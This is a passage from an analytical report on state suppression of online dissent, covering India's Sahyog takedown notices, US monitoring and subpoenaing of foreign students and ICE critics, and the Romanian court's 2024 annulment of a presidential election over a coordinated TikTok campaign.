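SFLC.in collects cases through a public tracker, which had recorded more than 200 posts about the autumn protests by mid-October. Its *Silencing Digital Dissent* (2026) lists journalists, opposition politicians, content creators and activists among the people affected. These people notice restrictions and complain about them, but a scammer whose fake investment page is taken down is unlikely to report it to a civil liberties group. The tracker therefore cannot show what share of all takedowns is political.

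The government's statement is just as hard to test, because the government does not publish the notices. Its further claim that all 298,000 links concerned cybercrime or other unlawful activity adds very little, since by definition an official asserts in every notice that something is unlawful. Even if a large majority of the takedowns were justified, many others could be abusive. If 95% of the links concerned fraud or sexual abuse, for example, the other 5% would still amount to 14,900 links in five months.

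The best independent check is Meta's breakdown for the second half of 2025, before automatic restriction increased the totals. Meta's *India* page attributes more than 22,000 items, over half of the 41,400 for the period, to court orders about AI-generated content on local politicians. Local police submitted these orders to Meta, but a court had issued them, so they went through more scrutiny than a Sahyog notice. Another 9,000 or so items followed directions from two central ministries and the Indian Cybercrime Coordination Centre, which runs Sahyog. The Centre's reports covered subjects including fraud, defamation and manipulated content.

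On this evidence, content about politicians made up a large part of what Meta restricted in India in late 2025, though other platforms may differ. The government could settle the question for 2026 by publishing a count of notices by subject and by authority. Surya and Usmani used India's right-to-information law to ask about Sahyog notices but got no answer.

### State governments with the same powers

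State police can use Sahyog too, which makes the portal available to whichever party governs the state. In Goa, which the BJP governs, the police filed a one-page complaint in April 2026 against an Instagram account with more than 150,000 followers. They accused the account of defaming "prominent persons such as the Chief Minister of Goa" but did not cite any posts. The account is now blocked in India, according to The Wire's *India Now Among Countries Where Facebook, Instagram Can Automatically Restrict Content*.

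In Punjab, which it governs, AAP has acted much like the governments it complains about. The Reporters' Collective's *The Two Faces of AAP* found that over several months the party filed copyright claims against journalists' pages that criticised the state government. Five pages with more than 3 million combined followers went down. In one case the Punjab police had also sent a notice.

Any party could have filed the copyright claims, but the police notice required government office. Punjab is a useful case because the same party was asking the Supreme Court to restore its pages in Gujarat around the time this reporting appeared. Its conduct in the two states suggests that the temptation comes with holding office and is not unique to the BJP.

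### Notices against the people who keep count

The government does not publish its orders, so outsiders depend on a few groups that collect them. On 3 November 2026, SFLC.in learned from X that the Delhi Police had apparently asked for 42 links to be removed. The links included accounts or posts belonging to SFLC.in itself, the Internet Freedom Foundation and @geoblockedindia, an account that compiles blocking orders. According to *When the Watchdogs Are Silenced* (York, 2026), the grounds included hate speech and defamation of the Rashtriya Swayamsevak Sangh (RSS), a Hindu nationalist organisation with close ties to the BJP.

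The police notices may not be genuine. SFLC.in called them "purportedly issued" by the police, and neither the Delhi Police nor the government had confirmed them by 8 November, according to *Takedown requests on X against Indian accounts that document online censorship* (2026). A few days earlier, the same three targets had received a legal notice from someone claiming to act for the RSS. If the police notices are real, the police asked a platform to hide the public record of police requests. Forged notices would mean that someone thought a police letterhead might be enough to get a critic's account blocked.

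## United States, 2025 to 2026: monitoring foreign students and critics of immigration enforcement

While Indian officials use Sahyog to get posts removed, two federal programmes in the United States have focused on the people who write them. One tries to cancel the visas of foreign students over pro-Palestinian speech. In the other, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and deports immigrants, looks for threats and criticism online and has sent agents to critics' homes. The earlier dispute over officials' reports to platforms produced no rule that helps these people, because officials don't need a platform's agreement to revoke a visa or visit someone's home.

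### AI review of student visa holders

In early 2025, senior officials said the State Department would use AI to help review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of student visa holders under a programme called "Catch and Revoke", according to Axios' *State Dept. to use AI to revoke visas of foreign students*. Reviewers would look for sympathy with terrorism after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023. Officials could revoke a student's visa over a post that appeared to endorse the attack and looked "pro-Hamas".

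The officials also planned to search government databases for visa holders the police had arrested, and to check news reports of demonstrations and Jewish students' lawsuits. They had already looked at 100,000 people in the student visa system and said they found no visa revocations under President Biden, even after an arrest or a suspension from university.

A government has good reason to keep out people who support terrorist attacks, and one senior official told Axios that it would be negligent to ignore public posts. But it is difficult to decide which posts show such support. A post mourning civilians in Gaza shares many words with one praising Hamas's October 2023 attack, and whoever writes the software's instructions decides how much sympathy with Palestinians counts as sympathy with Hamas.

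If few students praised the attack, even accurate software could flag mostly students who had not. An official who read the posts could clear most of those students, but only by correctly distinguishing protest from support for terrorism.

### How names reached the State Department

The best evidence about how the government found students comes from a lawsuit, and it involves much less AI. The American Association of University Professors (AAUP) and the Middle East Studies Association sued Rubio and other officials in March 2025. Fifteen witnesses testified at a nine-day trial that July. Afterwards the two associations set out their version of the evidence in AAUP's *Plaintiffs' Proposed Findings of Fact and Requested Rulings of Law* (2025), which describes this sequence:

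1. Senior leaders at Homeland Security Investigations, a branch of ICE, told its Office of Intelligence to write reports on pro-Palestinian protesters. They directed the office to Canary Mission, a website that publishes profiles of people it accuses of hostility to Israel or Jews.
2. The office formed a "Tiger Team" to get through the Canary Mission list quickly, and senior leaders supplied other lists. The team's reports recorded lawful protest and academic work, along with allegations that nobody had verified.
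3. The branch's National Security Division read each report and decided whether to refer the person to the State Department.
4. State Department officials decided whether to revoke the person's visa or declare them removable from the country.

The associations argue that the division only skimmed the reports and that its letters to the State Department made claims the reports did not support. If they are right, an unproven accusation from a private website could reach the State Department in an official government letter.

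This is one side's summary, written to win the case. The judge accepted its central claim, that the government had a policy of deporting people for their advocacy, though not necessarily every detail. Still, the associations had no obvious reason to play down the role of AI, and they describe officials working through lists of names that Canary Mission had already found.

The State Department sent a "Catch and Revoke" cable that, according to the AAUP filing, confirmed that officials would revoke visas over speech they considered pro-Hamas or antisemitic. The filing focuses on five noncitizens, including Mahmoud Khalil and Rümeysa Öztürk, and agents arrested and detained four of them. These cases are good evidence that the government punished people for their speech, but they do little to show that it used software to find them.

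### The rulings for students and professors

Judge William Young, of the federal district court in Massachusetts, ruled on 30 September 2025 that the policy violated the First Amendment. Rutgers AAUP's *Federal Judge Rules That Trump Administration Violated First Amendment* describes the policy as arresting, detaining and deporting noncitizen students and faculty for pro-Palestinian advocacy. In an order on 22 January 2026, Young found that Rubio and the Secretary of Homeland Security, Kristi Noem, had acted "intentionally and in concert", as quoted in AAUP's *Landmark Ruling Blocks Ideological Deportation Policy Targeting Pro-Palestine Scholars*.

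The January order declared the policy unconstitutional and set it aside, but its most practical protection covered only members of the associations that sued. If the government took immigration action against a member, a court would presume the action was retribution for speech unless the government produced clear evidence to the contrary, according to AIP's *International students and freedom of speech, 2*. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which represented the associations, reports that an appeals court has put this part of the order on hold.

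The government appealed, and the associations filed their own appeal (Knight First Amendment Institute, *Knight Institute Files Notice of Cross-Appeal*, 2026). The associations have since asked the appeals court to uphold Young's ruling and block the policy permanently (Knight First Amendment Institute, *Knight Institute Urges Appeals Court to Uphold Ruling Invalidating Trump Policy*).

On 28 August 2026, in *Stanford Daily v. Rubio* (2026), a second judge, Noël Wise in California, held that the government cannot use two provisions of the Immigration and Nationality Act to revoke visas or deport students because it disapproves of protected speech. Stanford University's student newspaper had sued Rubio because some international students were afraid to speak out, according to AP's *Trump cannot deport students for criticizing Israel, judge rules* (2026). Wise found that the practice discriminated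 against certain viewpoints and was unconstitutionally vague, according to Student Press Law Center's *Stanford Daily wins suit against targeting of international student speech* (2026). She wrote that Rubio's revocations and deportations targeted people whose speech he had "personally determined" to be unacceptable, as quoted in The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Daily wins free speech lawsuit against Trump administration*.

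The professors and the newspaper had an easier case than the plaintiffs in *Murthy v. Missouri* because the government had publicly announced what it was doing. In a January 2025 fact sheet, the White House told foreign residents who had joined "pro-jihadist" protests, "We will find you, and we will deport you". A government that kept its list secret and revoked a few visas without explanation would be harder to sue.

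Both judges ruled on what the government does to students after finding their speech, so officials may still be free to collect and sort students' public posts, with or without AI.

### What ICE asked a contractor to watch

ICE's programme also covers American citizens. In a work statement last edited on 28 May 2025, the agency asked for a contractor to monitor "all social media activities" in real time on nine platforms: Facebook, X, Instagram, Flickr, Snapchat, Bluesky, LinkedIn, Reddit and Pinterest. The contractor would send ICE a daily summary of negative references to the agency and rate posts about it as positive, neutral or negative. It would also track a user's emotions, topics and posting frequency over days, weeks or months. The Christian Science Monitor and a laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, uncovered the list of platforms, and YAC News' *ICE sought real-time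 social media watch and daily logs of criticism* (2026) summarises the document.

Besides reading posts, the contractor is allowed to use facial recognition, work out where users are, look for deleted posts and write psychological profiles, according to Maxwell (2026), in *UC Berkeley Investigation Finds ICE Plans to Monitor Social Media Users*. It must also file reports daily, weekly, monthly and annually, even if it has no activity to report. The contractor may therefore be tempted to report ordinary criticism on days when it finds little else.

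The stated purpose of ICE's social media monitoring is to find "potential threats and dangerous activities" that could disrupt the agency's lawful work, according to documents quoted in *ICE Deploying Tech to Monitor Social Media Constantly* (Wilkins, 2026). Contract documents that The Intercept reviewed cite a rise in threats to ICE's staff and leaders as the reason to look for negative discussion of them.

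Rating posts by tone is a poor way to find threats. It would flag "ICE is a disgrace and its director should resign," which is strongly negative but threatens nobody, and might well miss "His children get off the school bus at 3:15," which contains no hostile word but could be very dangerous under a photograph of an agent. Tone ratings are, however, a good way to find out who dislikes ICE, much as the imaginary housing ministry could find its critics by putting its own name into a query about attacks.

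ICE hired Amivero, a firm in Reston, Virginia, on 22 September 2025. The order has a ceiling of $8,186,089 over three years, of which ICE has committed $3.4 million, and contract data show an average of 15 full-time staff. The full amount would come to about $182,000 per worker per year, which suggests that much of the money pays for people rather than software. Talking Points Memo's *REVEALED* (2026), summarizing a Wall Street Journal investigation from August 2026, notes that Amivero subcontracted the work to the consulting firm Guidehouse.

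Hannah Critchfield, one of the Journal's reporters, described how the work is divided in an interview for PBS's *ICE Is Watching* (2026). Software constantly monitors public posts. Contractors turn the results into daily reports and send urgent alerts, for example when a neighbourhood group that warns people about ICE seems unusually active. They also compile a file on anyone whose posts they consider potentially threatening, including, where they can find them, the person's home address, date of birth, Social Security number, vehicle registration and criminal record. ICE staff then decide whether to investigate further.

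The number of sites the contractors watch is uncertain. Critchfield said the programme's notice called for more than 20, but Talking Points Memo quotes her article as saying nearly 20. The May work statement lists nine. ICE may have widened the list before it hired anyone, or the documents may count sites differently.

### Keywords without notice

ICE approved privacy rules for this monitoring in August 2025. YAC News reports that the privacy assessment describes searches using "threat-based keywords". That would restrict the monitoring if ICE follows it, but it is hard to reconcile with the work statement, because a search for words such as "kill" or "shoot" would miss most of the negative references that ICE wanted to see every day.

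The Office of Professional Responsibility, which runs the Amivero order, may also make one-off searches about members of the public it is targeting. Britain's counter-disinformation unit had a rule against using people's names as search terms, but its files still included its best-known critics.

ICE does not directly notify the people whose posts it collects. According to the assessment, they can avoid collection only by not posting or by limiting who can see their posts. Ana, the opposition volunteer, could keep her posts out of such a system by making her account private, but she would then have more or less stopped campaigning, because the public could no longer see them.

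The choice of the Office of Professional Responsibility is odd too, because it was ICE's internal affairs bureau, which investigated misconduct by the agency's own employees. It was also responsible for outside threats to staff. The people who should look into a complaint about an agent may now also be investigating the person who complained.

### From an email to a hotel

David Streever, an author and journalist in Rochester, New York, attracted ICE's attention with an email. In January 2026, federal agents in Minneapolis shot and killed Renée Good and Alex Pretti, two American citizens who were observing immigration operations. On 26 January, two days after Pretti's death, Streever wrote under his own name to Todd Lyons, then ICE's acting director. He compared Lyons to Reinhard Heydrich, an architect of the Holocaust, predicted that Lyons would be miserable with shame, and ended with "You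 will torment yourself until your last day on Earth".

Someone forwarded the email to the Office of Professional Responsibility. One of the office's officials later told a court that the email had "potential threatening undertones" and that the office opened an investigation because it knew nothing about Streever. *DHS defends investigating agency critics and giving them warning notices* (Joffe-Block, 2026) describes what happened next, based on the government's filings.

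On 23 June, five months after the email, two agents travelled more than 330 miles from New Jersey to Streever's house. His wife told them he was in Europe. Agents then tracked his return flight so that they could confront him at John F. Kennedy airport two days later. He got through the airport without meeting them, so they looked up the hotel he had listed with the border authorities. The hotel's staff would not tell them whether he had checked in. Streever was with his seven-year-old daughter when, according to the *Streever v. Mullin Complaint* (2026), a clerk woke him at about nine that evening to say that a federal agent was looking for him.

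The agents had left his wife a form headed "WARNING NOTICE". It said that he "may be in violation of federal law" and asked him to discontinue "the aforementioned behavior", meaning the email. It had a space for his signature and warned that ICE would take his receipt of the notice into account if he continued any criminal activity. On 30 June an agent reported that the office had run out of leads and closed the case. By then a Syracuse newspaper had written about Streever, and NPR had asked the Department of Homeland Security for comment.

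Streever sued on 6 July with help from the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free speech group. He says he has since held back from writing some things online. The government has asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that home visits with warnings about the law are "a critical tool" for preventing violence. Joffe-Block points out that the government's filing did not argue that the email was a threat it could prosecute. This omission is the weakest part of the government's position. Police sometimes have to visit a person to find out whether an ambiguous message is serious, but the five-month wait makes it hard to believe that anyone thought Lyons was in immediate danger.

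The government's account suggests that Streever's case did not come from ICE's surveillance programme, although Talking Points Memo describes it as apparently a product of that programme. In the government's account, the message went straight to the agency and a person passed it on. The searches that followed relied on government travel records, which no private monitoring company could have obtained. Agents needed only the message and access to border data in this case, but software that reads posts would let them do the same to more people.

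### Subpoenas to unmask anonymous critics

Streever had signed his email, but other people post anonymously, and the Department of Homeland Security has sent social media companies hundreds of subpoenas to identify them, according to the Journal. An agency issues an administrative subpoena itself, without a judge's prior approval, while a grand jury subpoena is part of a criminal investigation and is harder to fight.

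The *Streever v. Mullin Complaint* describes one of the administrative subpoenas, drawing on the targeted man's sworn statement in his own case. In late 2025, after reading a newspaper article about an Afghan asylum seeker, he sent a polite email to the ICE lawyer in the asylum seeker's case, asking him to use "common sense and decency". Five hours later, Google told the man that the department wanted his account information. About two weeks after that, two federal agents and a police officer questioned him at home about his opinions. The department withdrew the subpoena when he challenged it in court.

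The department has repeatedly withdrawn its demands for information about users. The American Civil Liberties Union of D.C. refers to three other cases in which the department dropped its subpoena before a judge could rule on it. The department also asked Reddit about 11 accounts that had posted "content critical of federal actions" in the second half of 2025, but gave up after Reddit objected to every request, according to Journal reporting quoted in Techdirt's *The Fake Free Speech President Has Unleashed ICE On Its Critics*. Each withdrawal keeps the user anonymous, but without a court order to stop, the department can send the same demand about someone else.

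Prosecutors then turned to grand juries, and in April 2026 they subpoenaed Reddit to appear before one in Washington, The Intercept (2026) reported. By late May the U.S. Attorney's Office there had demanded names, addresses and banking information from Reddit and X in requests covering at least two anonymous critics of immigration enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Wants to Know Who on Reddit, X Criticizes ICE's Tactics* (2026).

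The Journal found ten people, nine Americans and a Canadian, who had contested either kind of subpoena. By August 2026 their cases stood like this:

| Outcome | People |
|---|---|
| Judge upheld a grand jury subpoena | 4 |
| Government abandoned its attempt | 3 |
| Still pending | 3 |

Prosecutors had not filed charges in the four cases the government won. Ten people are too few to show how most subpoenas end, and these ten were also unusual because they all found out about the demand and managed to fight it.

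Many others may never have had the chance because, as Critchfield told PBS, the subpoenas ask companies not to reveal them to anyone, which leaves each company to decide whether to warn the user. Reddit and Meta gave her examples of requests they had resisted, but neither the companies nor the government publishes enough to show how often they resist. The government was trying to identify one Reddit user who had posted about ICE three times in the six weeks covered by the original subpoena, each time to criticise agents after one of the Minneapolis killings.

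Four anonymous users brought a class action that was made public in November 2026. Sellers (2026) reports in *The Trump Administration Is Using Subpoenas to Identify Online ICE Critics* that their ACLU lawyers have counted at least 35 subpoenas in what prosecutors call "Investigation 18", sent to companies including those behind Bluesky, Instagram and X. In the suit, the users call the investigation a "bad-faith investigation", according to Raw Story's *'Shocked and scared'* (2026).

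ICE used subpoenas like these before Trump returned to office. It sent nearly 500 administrative subpoenas to Meta, Google and Twitter from 2018 to 2020, according to EFF's *A List of ICE Subpoenas to Tech Companies* (2026). That total does not separate out subpoenas about critics, so we can't tell from it whether the problem has grown or only become more visible.

### Threats, doxxing and a missing number

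The department calls the allegation that it is silencing people "categorically FALSE" and says that ICE investigates only credible threats, in a statement quoted in Raw Story's *ICE builds round-the-clock hunt to unmask online accounts* (2026). The Office of Professional Responsibility investigated at least 131 incidents of threats and doxxing between January 2025 and March 2026. Doxxing usually means publishing someone's private details, such as a home address, so that others can find them.

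Federal agents face some real danger. A court convicted a man in Oklahoma of threatening, in posts on X, to kill federal agents. In Los Angeles, two women streamed live on Instagram as they followed an agent's car to the street where he lived. They said they had expected him to lead them to an immigration raid, but a court convicted them of stalking. Critchfield mentioned both cases to PBS. Neither shows that Amivero's contractors found the offenders, but both show why an agency would want to watch for such posts.

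The department also says that death threats against ICE officers have risen by 8,000% since Trump took office. That could mean a rise from 2 threats to 162 or from 200 to 16,200. According to YAC News, the department refused to provide the annual count behind the percentage. Yearly totals would not help an attacker, and they would let outsiders judge whether the monitoring is in proportion to the danger.

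The department's figures are even harder to interpret because of how it defines doxxing. Critchfield said it has described posting footage of an officer at work as doxxing, and has treated doxxing as a crime in itself. The law cited in ICE's warning notice is narrower. It applies to someone who publishes an official's restricted personal information intending to threaten or intimidate, or knowing that others will use it to do so. Some of the 131 incidents could therefore be people posting videos of arrests.

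Paigelynne Gonyea's case shows how hard it can be to tell which kind an incident is. On 23 June, the day agents visited Streever's house, two agents handed her a warning notice at the Syracuse polling place where she was working during New York's primary elections. They said she had doxxed an ICE agent on Instagram in January. She could find only one post she had made about an agent. It called for the indictment of Jonathan Ross, who shot Renée Good, and linked to the newspaper article that had named him.

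The department says that Gonyea published Ross's address. It showed Critchfield an image of another post, apparently from Gonyea's account, that gave Ross's name and then "of", with the rest blacked out. Gonyea denies posting the address. The agents waited five months, which made their accusation difficult to check because Instagram can erase all trace of a deleted post after 30 days. ICE has not charged her, and Maxwell reports that she has filed a public records request for the evidence.

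Federal agents confronted a critic of the government while people were voting, so the location invites suspicion. According to the complaint in Streever's case, the agents had tried her apartment first, which is a more ordinary explanation. But the post they were asking about was five months old, so they could have come back the next day.

### Zignal Labs and the other ICE office

Homeland Security Investigations, whose staff compiled the reports on student protesters, bought ICE's $5.7 million licence for monitoring software made by Zignal Labs. This purchase is separate from the Office of Professional Responsibility's order with Amivero. The two contracts are easy to confuse because both offices monitor social media.

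Zignal's software automates more of the monitoring than any tool used in the student cases. It uses machine learning and image recognition to sort posts into "curated detection feeds" that ICE staff can follow. It can also work out where someone recorded a TikTok video and identify people from patches and emblems in photographs, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *ICE launches AI-powered surveillance system to monitor millions online*.

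The company's other customers include the Secret Service, the Defense Department and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, which uses the software to monitor weather. The software is dual-use because tracking posts about flooded roads requires the same data collection, image recognition and mapping as tracking posts about ICE raids.

David Greene of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warned that such tools would let the government search for viewpoints it dislikes on a scale human reviewers could never manage. *No, ICE isn't terrorizing innocent families with social media surveillance*, in the conservative outlet The Blaze, dismissed the alarm over the contract as sensationalism. So far, Greene's warning is about what the software could do. The description of the feeds links them to deportation, and neither Streever nor Gonyea is known to have appeared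 in one.

### Critics and students, but no party

Foreign students and professors are documented targets. The government announced that it would punish their speech, officials wrote reports on them, agents arrested some of them, and two judges found that the practice violated the Constitution. The evidence about critics of ICE is also strong. The government's own court filings confirm that it pursued Streever, and the contract documents record a request for daily summaries of criticism.

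The targets that the Journal's reporters identified were individual citizens and activist networks that warn neighbours about ICE. None of the known cases involves a candidate, campaign or party organisation, and foreign students cannot vote in federal elections. On the scale used for the other countries, this is documented monitoring and punishment of critics, one level below action against an electoral opponent.

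Incumbents may still have gained politically from the monitoring. Immigration enforcement is one of the issues that most divides Trump's supporters from his opponents, so a programme that frightens critics of ICE will mostly frighten people who would vote against his party. Axios noted that the war in Gaza had split the Democratic base, and quoted a White House adviser as saying that polling was not the reason for the student programme, but that "it never hurts to be on the right side of an issue".

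ICE's daily summaries could show whether the monitoring has reached the opposition. Democratic politicians often criticise the agency on the platforms listed in the work statement, so a contractor who logged every negative reference would log theirs. Britain's unit had a written rule against flagging posts by parties and elected officials, but published accounts of ICE's work statement and privacy assessment mention no such exemption.

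## Romania: an election annulled over a coordinated TikTok campaign

On 6 December 2024, two days before the run-off, Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the presidential election because of an online campaign, mostly on TikTok, for Călin Georgescu. Georgescu, a far-right outsider running as an independent, was leading. A finding that online accounts had worked together contributed to the annulment.

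### Twelve days from vote to annulment

Georgescu polled below 1% at the start of November 2024 and 10.6% just before the first round, according to the Romanian Intelligence Service's *Note No. 1 to the Romanian Supreme Council for National Defense* (2024). On 24 November he came first with 22.94%. He was due to face Elena Lasconi, the leader of a centre-right liberal party, on 8 December. The Venice Commission's *Urgent Report on the Cancellation of Election Results by Constitutional Courts* (2025) sets out most of what happened next:

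- **27 November:** Two candidates ask the Constitutional Court to annul the first round, alleging campaign finance violations and deception of voters.
- **28 November:** The court orders a recount. The intelligence services present their findings to the national defence council.
- **2 December:** The court confirms the result.
- **4 December:** President Klaus Iohannis declassifies notes from the services.
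- **6 December:** The court opens a new case on its own initiative and annuls the election the same day.

The ruling cancelled votes already cast in the second round. It also extended Iohannis's term, which was due to end on 21 December, according to OSW's *Romania Constitutional Court annuls presidential election* (2024).

The authorities barred Georgescu from the May 2025 rerun, which Nicușor Dan, another independent, won. The exclusion was unusual by European standards. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, had found in 2009 that most of its member states let candidates stand again even if their own violations had caused an annulment. A criminal conviction can disqualify a candidate, but no court had convicted Georgescu over the campaign.

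### From 25,000 accounts to 76

The published notes do not name any detection software. They combine officials' own analysis with figures that TikTok gave them, and the counts vary enormously:

| Who counted | What they counted | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Romanian Intelligence Service | TikTok accounts "directly associated" with the campaign | 25,000 |
| Romanian Intelligence Service | Older accounts in that network that were almost silent until 11 November | 797 |
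| TikTok | Accounts that put the hashtag #CG11 on every video | 1,183 |
| TikTok | Accounts in that group that existed only to promote Georgescu | 76 |
| TikTok | Accounts that posted his name with a set string of emoji | 83 |

The Romanian Intelligence Service did not explain how it arrived at the figure of 25,000 accounts. The 797 older accounts, which it dated to 2016, make up only 3% of that total. Their sudden activity two weeks before the vote is suspicious, but many people who ignore politics for years start posting just before an election.

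The best evidence of coordination comes from Telegram. A channel called @propagatorcg gave subscribers videos to share, hashtags to use and instructions for altering copied clips so that TikTok would treat them as original. Supporters of India's governing party had organised in much the same way on WhatsApp in 2019. The Romanian channel had 1,088 subscribers on the day of the first round and 5,005 a week later, so most joined after Georgescu had won that round.

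DFRLab's *Rise of unknown Romanian presidential candidate* (2024), an outside analysis, also found bursts of activity on Telegram and TikTok before the candidate's rise, and noted that coordination is not illegal in itself. TikTok linked the #CG11 accounts, apart from the 76, to real people posting voluntarily, though hashtags alone would not have distinguished them from the 76.

The intelligence service also looked for technical links and found that the accounts did not share IP addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections. It treated this as a deliberate tactic, but 25,000 supporters posting from their own homes would also have separate addresses. If investigators count both shared and separate addresses as evidence of a coordinated campaign, the test cannot clear anyone.

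TikTok later reported more fake activity than its first figures suggested, including a network of 27,217 accounts run through a seller of fake engagement, according to the investigative outlet VSquare. TikTok (2024) also said it had acted against 4,453 inauthentic accounts aimed at Romanians. It is therefore well established that some accounts coordinated and that some were fake, but much less certain that they formed the single network of 25,000 that the intelligence service described.

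### The case against Russia

Investigators can infer who was behind a campaign from technical traces, payments, its resemblance to earlier campaigns, and motive. In the notes published before the annulment, the case against Russia rests almost entirely on resemblance and motive.

The Romanian Intelligence Service's *Note No. 2 to the Romanian Supreme Council for National Defense* (2024) comes closest to a direct accusation. It lists conclusions from an analysis it attributes to TikTok, including that a state actor "allegedly" coordinated the accounts. The same list credits "a very good digital marketing company" and adds that TikTok believed the accounts were basically coordinated volunteers. The note gives no evidence that a state hired a marketing company to organise volunteers, though one could have. TikTok said publicly that it had found no external influence, according to Romania Insider's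 *TikTok rejects Romania's allegation of preferential treatment given to far-right presidential candidate*.

The Romanian Foreign Intelligence Service's *Analysis of national security risks* (2024) explains why Russia would want to interfere and how it has done so elsewhere, but does not connect Russia to any of the TikTok accounts. The published text is only an extract from a much longer report that the government and the president received, according to Spotmedia's *Analysis of declassified reports*. The rest may contain better evidence, but voters could not check.

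The notes also report more than 85,000 cyberattacks on election systems. The Romanian Intelligence Service thought their scale suggested that a state was behind them, but it had no clear data on who was responsible or whether the attacks had affected the election. The telecommunications service that ran the vote-counting systems acknowledged attacks but did not mention a break-in, according to Spotmedia's *Conflict between SRI and STS regarding the cybersecurity of elections*. Even proof that Russia had attacked a server would not show who had organised posts on TikTok.

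Sceptics have overstated their case as well. Brussels Signal's *Zero evidence* (2025) argued that the documents contain no suggestion of foreign funding, but the first intelligence note describes a South African company that offered Romanian influencers €1,000 to share a video. The offer suggests possible foreign funding, though it does not point to Russia.

Georgescu's main known supporter was a Romanian TikTok user, "bogpr", whom the intelligence service named as Bogdan Peșchir. TikTok confirmed that bogpr had paid $381,000 in the month before the vote to users who were promoting Georgescu. *The Great Data Standoff* (2025), a paper on researchers' access to platform data, lists gifts to livestreamers among the suspected methods. Viewers buy these gifts with TikTok's virtual coins, so a supporter can pay people who promote a candidate without buying an advertisement. VSquare reported in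 2025 that the authorities had formally accused Georgescu's main supporter of buying votes, but that nobody had yet proved Russian influence.

### A trail that led to the governing coalition

The clearest example of how attribution can go wrong is a campaign that used the hashtag #echilibrusiverticalitate ("balance and verticality"). About 130 influencers made videos from a script describing the ideal president, and earned about 400 lei (€80) for every 20,000 followers they had. The script did not name a candidate, but comments under the videos named Georgescu, and some of them appeared to come from fake accounts.

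The Romanian Ministry of Internal Affairs' *Information Note* called this campaign "identical" to one that Russia had run in Ukraine. In both, organisers paid minor influencers, gave them detailed instructions and later deleted traces of the campaign. The ministry suspected that the company behind the Romanian order was fake. It found that most of the influencers had not known they were promoting anyone in particular.

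Within three weeks of the annulment, the Romanian news site Snoop reported that the tax authority had traced the money for the campaign to the National Liberal Party. Euronews (2024) reported that the party had hired Kensington Communication to run the campaign and that the videos received 2.4 million views. The Liberals were the junior partner in the outgoing government, and their own candidate came fifth, according to *Report ties Romanian Liberals to TikTok* (2024), a news report copied on the blog viralshowbizpinay.

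Kensington denied promoting Georgescu. The firm said it had chosen a different hashtag, "balance and sincerity", and that someone else had changed it on FameUp, the marketplace where influencers picked up the work (Spotmedia, *The company that carried out PNL's TikTok campaigns denies promoting Călin Georgescu*). It announced a criminal complaint.

It is unclear whether someone hijacked the governing party's advertising, Georgescu's fans took advantage of a vague script, or someone involved in the campaign wanted to help him. A Russian operator could still have written the comments. Snoop's account depends on a confidential source who knew the tax authority's findings. But if the account is right, officials saw a Russian method in a campaign that a Romanian governing party had paid for.

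The campaign's resemblance to others misled people about who was behind it, because it used ordinary influencer marketing, which any advertiser can buy. Payment records were better evidence, but tracing them took longer than the 12 days between the vote and the ruling. The Constitutional Court opened and decided the case in one day, so it had no time to investigate who had paid.

### Did the campaign change the result?

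The first intelligence note asserts that the TikTok campaign secured Georgescu's victory. Its evidence is that his poll numbers rose as the accounts became more active. The campaign may have won him votes, but his growing popularity may instead have led more people to post about him. The final polls gave him less than half of his eventual vote share, so they may have been missing his supporters all along.

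The Ministry of Internal Affairs, however, had not identified artificial amplification on TikTok up to election day. It said views surged to hundreds of millions after 25 November, which was too late to influence the first round.

The fake engagement and paid videos may still have changed the result. To test that, researchers would need to know which voters saw the material and whether similar voters who did not see it voted differently. None of the published notes includes such a comparison.

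### What the court relied on

The Constitutional Court of Romania's *Hotărârea nr.32* (2024) bases the annulment on election law. This was sensible, because undeclared money can make an election unfair whoever supplied it. The court wrote that states and other outside bodies must not run propaganda campaigns in elections, but it did not find that a particular state had done so, and the ruling does not name Russia or Georgescu.

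One candidate reported a campaign budget of zero. The court found this incompatible with the scale of his campaign and with the intelligence notes. Much of the material promoting him also lacked the labels that Romanian law requires on election advertising.

The court's other main argument was unequal treatment. According to the second intelligence note, TikTok did not label Georgescu's videos as a candidate's content, while it heavily filtered his rivals' posts. On 20 November the electoral bureau ordered the removal of his unlabelled material. Two days later TikTok confirmed it had blocked the posts in Romania, but officials found that Romanians could still see some on election day. If that is accurate, the candidates who followed the labelling rules were at a disadvantage.

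This is a serious case for an investigation and probably for penalties, but a weaker one for annulment, because the ruling too readily treats support for a candidate as conduct by that candidate. It refers to "the candidate who manipulated digital technologies", but a wealthy fan can send gifts to livestreamers without the candidate's knowledge. Georgescu's official account had posted 23% of the 2,912 comments that used the set string of emoji, which is some evidence of a closer connection, but the ruling does not mention those comments.

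### Measured against the Venice Commission's standard

The Venice Commission set a high threshold for annulling an election. A court must clearly establish serious irregularities that raise "genuine and objective doubts" about the result. The court does not have to prove that the irregularities changed the result, which the commission thought would be too much to ask. The commission also accepted that foreign interference and online campaigning could, in principle, justify annulment.

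| Venice Commission standard | The Romanian ruling |
|---|---|
| State precisely what the violations were and what proves them | Cites the zero budget, missing labels and the intelligence notes, but no specific account, post or payment |
| Do not rely solely on classified intelligence | Relies on notes declassified two days earlier, without the data behind them |
| Let the affected parties submit their views and evidence | Records no submission from any candidate |
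| Explain why the irregularities may have affected the outcome | Says that the campaign distorted voters' will, but does not estimate the effect |
| Act without a complaint only in exceptional cases and under clear rules | Relies on a general duty to oversee presidential elections |

Declassification met the rule on secret evidence only in a narrow sense, because anyone could read the figure of 25,000 but nobody outside the intelligence services could check it. The lack of a hearing is harder to excuse, because the court could have postponed the run-off and given the candidates a day or two to respond. Georgescu could have answered questions about his funding, and TikTok could have disputed the count.

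Romanian law may set a stricter test than the commission's minimum. The commission listed Romania among the countries that appear to require proof that irregularities more likely than not affected the result. It also noted that the law on presidential elections has detailed rules for annulment at a competitor's request, which the ruling did not mention.

The commission did not rule on the facts of the Romanian case. Others have applied its standards and criticized the annulment, including the Romanian rights group APADOR-CH in *The 2024 cancellation of the Romanian presidential elections violated several democratic standards*. Verfassungsblog's *The Second Round that Wasn't* (2024) called the decision "extreme and deeply concerning" and stressed that the court had declined to annul the same vote four days earlier.

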